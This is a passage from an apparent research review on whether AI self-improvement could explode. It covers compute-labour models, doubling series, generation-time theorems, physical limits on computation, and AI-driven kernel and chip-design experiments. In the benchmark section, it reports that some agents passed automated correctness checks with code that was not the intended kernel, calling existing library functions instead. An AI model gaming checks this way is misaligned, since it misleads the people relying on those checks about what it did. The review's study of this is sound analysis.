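| σ | 100 times the labour, same compute | A million times the labour, same compute | 100 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
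| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | 100 times |

Algorithms of quality A then improve in proportion to A<sup>φ</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>. Whitfill and Wu show that, with fixed compute and AI that can replace human researchers, growth explodes if

- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ is 1
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1.

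Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. With these values, the left-hand sides are 1.35, 1.05 and 0.75, so growth in the same model explodes in the first two cases and fades out in the third. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI.

The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, σ is high. This method gives an estimate of 2.58.

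Their second method measures compute by the number of experiments it allows at close to the size of the largest current models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This method gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

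The two opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this implies a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

People who expect substitution argue that abundant AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Davidson and Houlden also point out that rising compute has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments, because frontier models grew as well, yet software kept improving. They cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. The median equation predicts 50%, and the figure would be 75% if labour and compute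 were perfect complements and a company had no compute to spare. These guesses are evidence against a σ near zero, but they concern a tenfold change, while the simulation starts by multiplying labour by 900.

Sceptics reply that new ideas eventually need testing in large experiments, however many researchers propose them. Later models have not settled the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly leaves out when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

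A low σ makes new hardware more important. Suppose σ is below 1 but research compute rises as A<sup>k</sup>, with k below 1. Compute is still the scarcer input, so research effort grows roughly as A<sup>k</sup>, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λk > 1. With φ at 0.75 and λ at 0.6, k must exceed about 0.42. Labour could cause an explosion in this case only if it also expanded the supply of chips.

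If the second method is right, buying more chips might not be enough. A company that gets ten times as many chips but also uses ten times as much compute to train its largest model can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. To run more, it would have to devote a larger share of its compute to research.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add up the strengths of the feedback loops. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. To get the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates without outside help if

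E<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>·E<sub>3</sub> > 1.

E<sub>1</sub> is the direct effect of current algorithms on the rate of finding new ones. E<sub>2</sub> is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and E<sub>3</sub> is the effect of better algorithms on capability. The basic model holds training compute fixed.

New hardware adds another loop to the sum. In the earlier example with C = A<sup>0.5</sup>, the direct loop has a strength of 0.8 and the loop through compute adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an economic version, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more compute. They also expect that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of compute.

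Their rough test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would rise about 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%.

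The feedback is therefore probably too weak now, although Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that it has been getting stronger. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. Algorithmic progress has also depended on growing compute, so the feedback might be weaker than estimated if compute stopped growing.

### Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year and 6 months

The best-known argument for a hardware explosion is much older than these models. Ord describes a version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI then takes over their work. After the first doubling, the AI engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

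2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Computers would be infinitely fast after four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same series in an essay of 1996, *Staring into the Singularity*.

The series assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much thinking as the last, it takes 75% as long, and the total time rises to eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and there is no blow-up. Ord notes that keeping up Moore's law has required more and more labour, as well as more capital.

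It also assumes that thinking faster is enough to design better chips. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) separates processing speed from the ability to learn without limit. Hall predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times faster and could read a book in a second. But he argued that chimpanzees would never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it. If the next kind of chip requires an idea that the AI engineers could never have, making them faster does not help.

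Manufacturing takes time too. Suppose each new chip spends a quarter of a year in the factory, however fast its designers think. After n doublings, the total time in years is

4(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>) + n/4.

The first part never exceeds four years, but the second grows without limit, so the sum diverges and there is no blow-up.

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years with no factory delay | Years with a fixed delay of 0.25 | Years if the delay shrinks by 10% each time |
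|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion times | 4.0 | 14.0 | 6.5 |

With the fixed delay, speed eventually doubles about every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This is still extremely fast, and physical limits might stop it before the difference from blow-up mattered much. If AI could also shorten the factory delay by 10% each time, the delays would total 2.5 years and the blow-up would return, after 6.5 years. Any minimum delay, even one second, would rule out the blow-up again.

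### Generation time

Ord generalises this result. The generation time is how long one round of improvement takes, from one version of the system to the next. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the generation time of round n, and let ΔA<sub>n</sub> be the improvement in that round. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if

- the sum of all the T<sub>n</sub> is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA<sub>n</sub> is infinite.

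The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to finish before some date, and the second ensures that together they raise capability above every finite level. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish by any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

Whether capability reaches infinity in finite time can depend on how long each round of improvement takes. Under the equation dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, capability starting at A = 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvement instead happens in rounds of equal length, each adding A<sup>2</sup>, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. A system that improves by only one point per round does reach infinity in finite time if each round takes half as long as the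 last.

The blow-up criterion of Jafari and colleagues is correct for their equation, which assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In the example with an exponent of 1.2, blow-up comes after five years if a is 1 per year. If improvements take effect only once every three months, the same exponent produces no blow-up, and software is about 2,400 times its starting level after five years.

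Generation times can also shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. If T<sub>n</sub> is 1/n, the times approach zero but their sum is infinite, whereas if T<sub>n</sub> is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, the sum is finite. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found nearly the same threshold when he studied faster computers. In his model, blow-up occurs if the speed of the nth generation grows as n<sup>2</sup>, but not if it grows as n.

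Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since each kind of improvement probably has some minimum duration. He considers a sequence of four phases plausible:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth accelerates.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth continues at a faster exponential rate.
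4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Faster chips shorten the rounds in this sequence that consist mainly of computing, such as training a model. But each round of chip improvement includes the time needed to make the chips, so the hardware loop may reach its minimum generation time early. The software loop could meanwhile continue on the existing chips.

The theorem also limits what measurements can establish. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, capability would be finite on every date. Past rounds can't show whether the generation times add up to a finite total without strong assumptions, because the total depends on all future rounds. Ord therefore treats a measured feedback strength above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that AI companies could report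 their generation times. He adds that growth without blow-up could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Buying chips instead of designing them

These models do not specify who makes the chips. J. Storrs Hall's 2009 Foresight Institute essay, *Singularity, part 3*, contains the argument about buying hardware that Yampolskiy later summarised. Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working on improving AI. If their combined work improved AI at the pace of Moore's law, or roughly 60% a year, one AI as productive as one person would improve itself by about 0.002% a year. He concluded that this AI would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

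According to Hall, an AI that is good at designing chips should still trade. It could sell its designs and buy better software with the money. It might eventually become as productive as today's whole chip industry, but by then the industry would have improved too, partly by employing other AIs. Hall therefore expected any AI that developed everything by itself to fall further and further behind the market.

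Hall also imagined replacing all 30,000 researchers with AI copies that run on rented computers. Their budget would stay the same while computing became cheaper and their software improved. Their output would more than triple each year, and after ten years they would do the work of about five billion people. Hall regarded this as an upper limit on self-improvement. Processors, memory and communications improve at different rates, and he expected the slowest of them to hold back the rest.

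When a single AI buys its chips, its compute grows at a rate set by the chip industry, and the earlier equation gives exponential growth with no blow-up. This holds only while that AI and others like it have little effect on how fast chips improve. If AIs do much of the industry's research, their improvement speeds up the growth of compute, and the feedback loop then runs through the market.

The argument is weaker for a large AI developer than for a single AI. In one of Davidson and Houlden's illustrations, a company starts with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would do the work of 900,000 people, or 30 times the research community in Hall's estimate. Such a company might design better chips than it could buy, but it would still have good reason to pay an existing manufacturer to make them, because faster thinking would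 not give it a factory. Hall's argument also assumes willing sellers, and a government or a competitor might refuse to let the company buy advanced chips.

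## Physical limits on computing hardware

The laws of physics limit how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can run and how much memory fits into a given space. Better hardware can raise the time and memory limits assumed in a theorem, but it can't remove them as long as the system has a fixed amount of matter, energy and space. A system that keeps expanding has no fixed limit, but its computing power must eventually grow much more slowly than exponentially.

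### Heat, speed and memory

Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2

of heat, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. If a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before, the old information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the random motion of molecules.

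Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, once refrigeration is included. At 3 kelvin, each erasure releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at the higher temperature.

A separate limit applies to speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated quantum system needs a time of at least

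h/4E

to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A system that switches back and forth between two states can make 4E/h changes per second, but one that runs through a long sequence of different states can make only 2E/h. Adding a joule to a computer can therefore raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second. The computer only has to contain this joule, not use it up, so the limit applies even to a computer that gives off no heat.

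The theorem limits computing speed only if every operation moves the system to a distinguishable state, as Levitin and Toffoli assume in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009). *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes systems whose computing speed relative to their energy grows without limit as the calculation gets longer. Jordan argues that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that proving a speed limit would also require limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

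In the 1960s Hans Bremermann had already proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram. He treated all the computer's mass as usable energy and relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting this relation, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also calls his treatment largely disputed. His number is better supported than his argument, since 4E/h with E = mc² is exactly four times Bremermann's limit.

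For memory, Jacob Bekenstein's bound states that a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. Bekenstein assumed that black holes obey the laws of thermodynamics, which they would violate if they could swallow a denser memory. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the bound is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. It falls as the sphere shrinks. By the time the kilogram is small enough to be a black hole, it can hold only 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or about 5 million gigabytes.

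### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so its maximum speed, 4E/h, is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. He estimated its maximum memory from the number of states available to radiation with that much energy in a litre, which gives 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. This memory estimate is far below Bekenstein's bound because it assumes a specific kind of matter.

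The calculation assumes that all the matter has turned into energy and that this energy can be controlled completely. The memory would be at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, the computer would have to make fewer than one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Even then, removing the errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about the output of the Sun. Each bit could also flip billions of times before a signal crossed the litre, so the computer would reach full speed only on work that divides into a huge number of independent parts.

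Lloyd also describes a less extreme version made of ordinary matter. With one bit on each atomic nucleus, a kilogram could store about 10<sup>25</sup> bits and perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. Moving data in and out would still be slow. At 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, reading just 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another would take about 3,000 years.

Both computers have finite memory, so the argument that a machine with m bits has at most 2<sup>m</sup> versions applies to them as well.

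### How many doublings remain

NVIDIA lists its Rubin accelerator at 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> four-bit operations per second. This peak figure includes operations the chip can skip because a number is zero. A 100-megawatt data centre of these chips performs 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> such operations per second, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. NVIDIA doesn't give the accelerator's mass, so the comparison below assumes one kilogram.

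The table also includes two limits on energy efficiency. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far CMOS, the present technology for digital chips, can improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates Landauer's limit for eight-bit arithmetic by assuming that each operation erases about ten bits.

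| Limit | Value at the limit | Current value | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's kilogram | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 113 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter | 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 77 |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit arithmetic | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule | 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 22 |
| CMOS, 4-bit arithmetic | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 8 |

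The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the limit divided by the current value. For Lloyd's kilogram, this is log<sub>2</sub>(1.1 × 10<sup>34</sup>), or about 113. If the accelerator and its cooling weigh ten kilograms, the limit allows about three more doublings. But a four-bit operation on a chip involves between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, and counting each switch as an operation lowers the 113 to between 102 and 108.

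About 36 of the 113 doublings would require turning the computer's matter into energy. Ordinary chips also perform far fewer operations than their energy would allow because, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out, each logic gate moves millions of electrons.

At one doubling every two years, 113 doublings would take 226 years. Lloyd made a similar calculation for older computers and got 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last that long. In Solomonoff's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, all 113 would fit into four years. A physical limit would therefore stop such a blow-up only shortly before the predicted date. Jafari and colleagues' model includes such caps, based on Landauer's limit and on limits to memory and communication.

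### The limit of present chips

Ho and colleagues calculate the energy for each operation by adding the energy that transistors and wires use:

E = QN + CLNV².

N transistors switch, and each gives off Q joules. A transistor needs roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum to work reliably. Each switch also charges a wire of average length L, with capacitance C per metre, to a voltage V. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity, drew values at random, and obtained a typical limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the eight doublings in the table could easily be six or ten.

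Later forecasts rely on this estimate. Forethought uses it to estimate how much current chip technology can still improve. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, combines it with 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates to get a ceiling of about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations per year for the whole world. That is 4 trillion times the largest training run that *GATE* took as its starting point.

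*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules) per operation, much higher than Ho and colleagues' limit, which corresponds to about 0.2 femtojoules. It also reports that progress is already flattening. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin is already 50 femtojoules, so a floor of 100 can't apply to four-bit arithmetic, though it may be realistic for more precise calculations.

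There is other evidence of a slowdown. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that peak four-bit efficiency per chip fell from about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule for NVIDIA's B200 in 2024 to 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for Rubin, because the newer chip draws more power. He adds that Rubin makes up for this with faster memory and connections, which let real programs use more of its capacity.

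Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% a year for the leading systems. At these rates, CMOS would reach its limit in 16 to 19 years, which is soon enough to matter for many forecasts, unlike Lloyd's limits for a one-kilogram computer. However, *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that people who claim to know the physical limits of chip components have often underestimated how much they can improve. It also reports that one target in the industry's roadmap slipped from 2028 to 2033.

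Total computing power could keep growing after hardware reached the efficiency limit, because owners could still add machines and electricity. Sharma estimates that data centres used only 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, and concludes that physical capacity does not limit AI today. But the cost of energy would set a minimum price for computing. In 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, an NVIDIA H100 chip cost $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips became free and 207 times as efficient, and electricity prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing, which is only 11 doublings.

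### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. A NOT gate discards nothing, because its output determines its input. An AND gate discards information, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs.

Lloyd describes a replacement, the Toffoli gate, with three inputs and three outputs. It leaves X and Y unchanged and flips Z if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends as X AND Y. Because X and Y are unchanged, running the gate again restores the original inputs.

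In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such reversible steps are enough for any computation. A computer can do the calculation, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results. This takes extra time and memory, but in principle there is no minimum amount of heat that the computer must release per step.

If each of the 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second in the kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, more than a hundred times what the Earth radiates. With reversible computing, it would have to erase only its errors. One error per billion operations would still produce about 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, so errors would have to be much rarer than that.

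According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues leave these circuits out of their estimate because using them would require a substantial redesign of present chips. So energy efficiency could improve by more than the 22 doublings to Landauer's limit. But the limits on speed and memory also apply to reversible computers.

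### Growth at the speed of light

A system can also expand into new space, but no faster than light. After a time t, a system that started in one place can occupy at most a volume of

(4/3)π(ct)³.

If each cubic metre provides a fixed amount of computing power, the total can grow no faster than t³, where t is time. Better designs could make the total grow faster for a while, until each cubic metre reached its physical limits.

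If a system has filled all the space it could reach in 1,000 years, its volume can grow by at most a third in the next 100 years. Computing power that doubled every two years would grow 10<sup>15</sup>-fold in that time. Doubling the volume would take 260 years, and doubling it again would take another 327.

Because of gravity, computing hardware cannot keep growing even as fast as t³. A solid computer as dense as water would become a black hole once its radius reached 400 million kilometres, a distance that light covers in 22 minutes. A larger computer would have to be less dense on average. Its parts would also take longer to communicate, since sending a signal 1,000 light-years and getting a reply takes at least 2,000 years.

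Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations on 10<sup>90</sup> bits since it began. After 343 doublings in speed, a Rubin accelerator would exceed this number of operations in one second.

A system that improves itself forever without repeating a version needs memory that keeps growing. It could add memory by spreading through space for as long as it kept finding new matter. Cosmologists think the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which would put most galaxies permanently out of reach, so this growth would probably end.

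All these limits depend on current physics. Lloyd acknowledges, for example, that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether a black hole can compute. New discoveries could raise or lower the numbers, but they would allow unlimited computing in a fixed space only if they permitted unlimited speed or memory there. They would allow exponential growth through expansion only if they permitted travel faster than light.

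### From matter to intelligence

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) argues that more complex systems need more matter because they have more components. He concludes that the amount of matter in the universe sets a "definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence".

This argument assumes that greater intelligence requires greater complexity, but a good reasoner can be simpler than a bad one. Bekenstein's bound supports the conclusion better. If a region can hold only finitely many bits, it can hold only finitely many different digital computers, and one of them must have the highest score on any given test. This proves a limit for a fixed region. Yampolskiy adds that his limit holds even if there are many universes, but that would not follow if a system could reach unlimited matter in them.

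The proof doesn't show how high the limit is, because the same hardware can run better or worse software. Forethought estimates, in what it calls a rough research note, that better software could have the same effect as up to 10<sup>12</sup> times more computing power, while improving chips up to Landauer's limit could provide about 10<sup>6</sup> times more. By Sharma's central estimate, a Rubin accelerator already performs five times as many operations per second as a human brain, but this doesn't show which is more intelligent.

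Quantifying the limit also requires a measure of intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) derives a minimum energy per unit of intelligence, but only by assuming such a measure. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if people agree on what to count as the system, its task and the resources it uses.

Problems that take exponential time can remain infeasible even for a computer running at the maximum speed physics allows. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could test one encryption key per operation, it would take about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> years to try every possible 256-bit key, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe.

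## Experiments in which AI improved chips or the code that runs on them

Today's chips are well short of the physical limits, and engineers have begun to use AI systems to improve them. In most experiments so far, an AI system writes faster code for an existing chip, while in others it improves part of a new chip's design. At least one company, OpenAI, has also run a language model on a manufactured chip that the company's earlier models helped design.

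### Faster code on the same chips

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses Google's Gemini language models to improve programs. A person gives it a starting program, instructions, and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then repeatedly takes earlier programs from a database, has the language models change them, tests the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database.

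The team applied AlphaEvolve to the training of Gemini itself. The training code multiplies large matrices with a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles. Small tiles waste time on moving data, while tiles that are too large don't fit into the chip's fast memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the tile size. The team timed the candidates on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and set aside half of the matrix sizes for a final test. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with one written by Google's experts, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

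These two percentages imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only that much. Ten successive cuts of 1% would shorten training by about 10%. The team called its gains moderate and said that improvements took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processors are idle. For each machine with room for the job, let c be the share of its free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the lowest value of

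c + m + m/c + c/m.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule tends to use up processors and memory together. Suppose a job needs 5 processors and 50 gigabytes. A machine with 10 processors and 100 gigabytes free gets a value of 3, and one with 10 processors and 500 gigabytes free gets 5.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine, which leaves the second machine's memory free for a job that needs it.

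Engineers tested the rule in a simulator of Google's data centres before introducing it in all of them. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, and Google DeepMind reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google would need about 99 gains of this size to double its usable capacity. The rule adds no machines, but it would still count as an increase in a growth model that includes only usable compute.

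Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger gains. The company gives each new version of its model Claude some code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People choose the goal and the measure of success, and Claude does all the other work. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

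The new code makes better use of the chip, but the maximum number of operations the chip can perform per second is unchanged. A theorem that assumes fixed computing power therefore still covers a system that improves itself in this way.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Experts had already tuned the Gemini kernel, which may be why AlphaEvolve sped it up by only 23%. Even a 52-fold speedup of that kernel would cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%. The test is better evidence for comparing the models, since each was given the same task.

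### How close machine-written code comes to a chip's limit

Other researchers have tested language models on a wider range of kernels. *EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits work on a kernel into choosing an algorithm and then tuning it for the chip. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's entry in a programming contest. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that Alibaba researchers built from records of more than 10,000 accelerators in daily use.

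| Study | Task | Comparison | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A standard set of kernels and some real workloads | PyTorch, a widely used AI library | 2.13 times faster on average | Principles from expert programmers |
| Shui and colleagues | Five operations on NVIDIA's B200 chip | Code supplied by the contest | 1.12 to 29.68 times faster | Instructions, reference code and directions for optimisation |
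| Yang and colleagues | 30 operations from Alibaba's servers | The theoretical limit of the chip | 10.7% of the limit for the best of six agents | The task descriptions and reference programs |

The first two groups measured their own systems against existing code, so their results depend on how good that code was. Baidu's agents, working on the same kind of chip each time, achieved speed-ups of 1.62, 18.05, 29.68, 1.12 and 13.70. Kernels written with expert direction were faster than those the agents wrote on their own.

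Alibaba's test avoids this problem by comparing each kernel with the chip. Suppose a task needs F operations and has to move M bytes of data. If the chip can perform P operations and move β bytes per second, the task takes at least

max(F/P, M/β)

seconds. Engineers call this the roofline. A task with 10<sup>12</sup> operations and 10<sup>10</sup> bytes, on a chip with P = 10<sup>15</sup> and β = 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, needs 1 millisecond for the arithmetic and 2.5 milliseconds for the data. Its limit is 2.5 milliseconds, and a kernel that reaches 10.7% of the limit takes about 23.

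Better code could therefore make this kernel at most about nine times faster. Any further speedup would require an algorithm that does less work or a different chip. Doubling the chip's memory speed would lower the kernel's minimum running time from 2.5 to 1.25 milliseconds, but doubling its arithmetic speed would not change it. Every algorithm that self-improving software uses on a fixed chip has a limit of this kind.

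None of the six agents matched the kernels that Alibaba already used. Some also produced code that passed the automatic correctness checks without being the intended improvement. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, gave correct results in 84.8% of cases but wrote real code in the required language in only 43.8%, often calling existing PyTorch functions instead.

Yang and colleagues then gave an agent 298 files of reference kernels, 244 documents about optimisation, and a procedure for starting over when it got stuck. In a smaller case study, a strong model improved from 28% to 42% of the limit, and its kernels overtook the hand-tuned ones on both attention operations. Attention lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another. One of the benchmark's 30 operations, also a form of attention, carries 36% of the weight. The improvement is substantial, but the agent gained much from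 what human engineers had written down.

### Changes to a chip's design

AlphaEvolve made a small change to a heavily optimised circuit that multiplies matrices on a TPU. Google's goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits, and removed some unnecessary bits. The TPU designers confirmed that the result was correct, and Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that an upcoming chip would include the change.

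However, the software that converts Verilog into logic gates found the same saving independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Finding the saving earlier could still help the engineers. Google published no figure for the area or power saved.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said the company had integrated a counterintuitive but efficient AlphaEvolve circuit into the silicon. He did not name the chip or give the size of the gain, and he may have meant the change from 2025. According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve also sped up, several-fold, the software that Substrate, a semiconductor company, uses to simulate how light prints patterns on chips. That software is part of developing a manufacturing process,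 though it doesn't make chips itself.

Google has used AI to decide where components go on a chip. A typical block of a chip contains some large components, mostly memory, and a huge number of small logic gates. If connected components are far apart, signals take more time and energy to travel along the wires between them. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a neural network that places the large components one by one on a grid, after which a conventional method places the gates. The network gets a higher reward for shorter wires and less crowding. It trains on earlier blocks before it starts on a new one.

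"A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" (2021) compared a neural network's layouts of TPU blocks with those of Google's engineers and of RePlAce, an academic placement program. The paper reported that the network matched or beat the engineers on power, speed and area in less than six hours, while the engineers needed months. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

Other chip designers doubted the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public circuits. They found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that tries random changes, often produced better layouts. Igor Markov, another specialist, objected that Google had not released enough data to reproduce the original results.

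Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not run the method as published. The group had skipped the pre-training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, and stopped training too soon. The Google researchers also considered the test circuits too old to represent modern chips. These serious differences weaken the negative result, but they don't establish the original claim, because Google's TPU blocks are private and outsiders can't repeat the comparison with its engineers.

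There is better evidence that Google found the layouts useful. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip laid out blocks of three manufactured chips (TPU v5e, TPU v5p and Trillium), doing a larger share of the layout in each generation and using shorter wires than the human team. In the energy formula of Ho and colleagues, wire length affects only the energy used to charge the wires, so making the wires 5% shorter saves at most 5% of the energy per operation. Better layouts also can't add transistors or make them switch with less energy.

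### Processors designed by language-model agents

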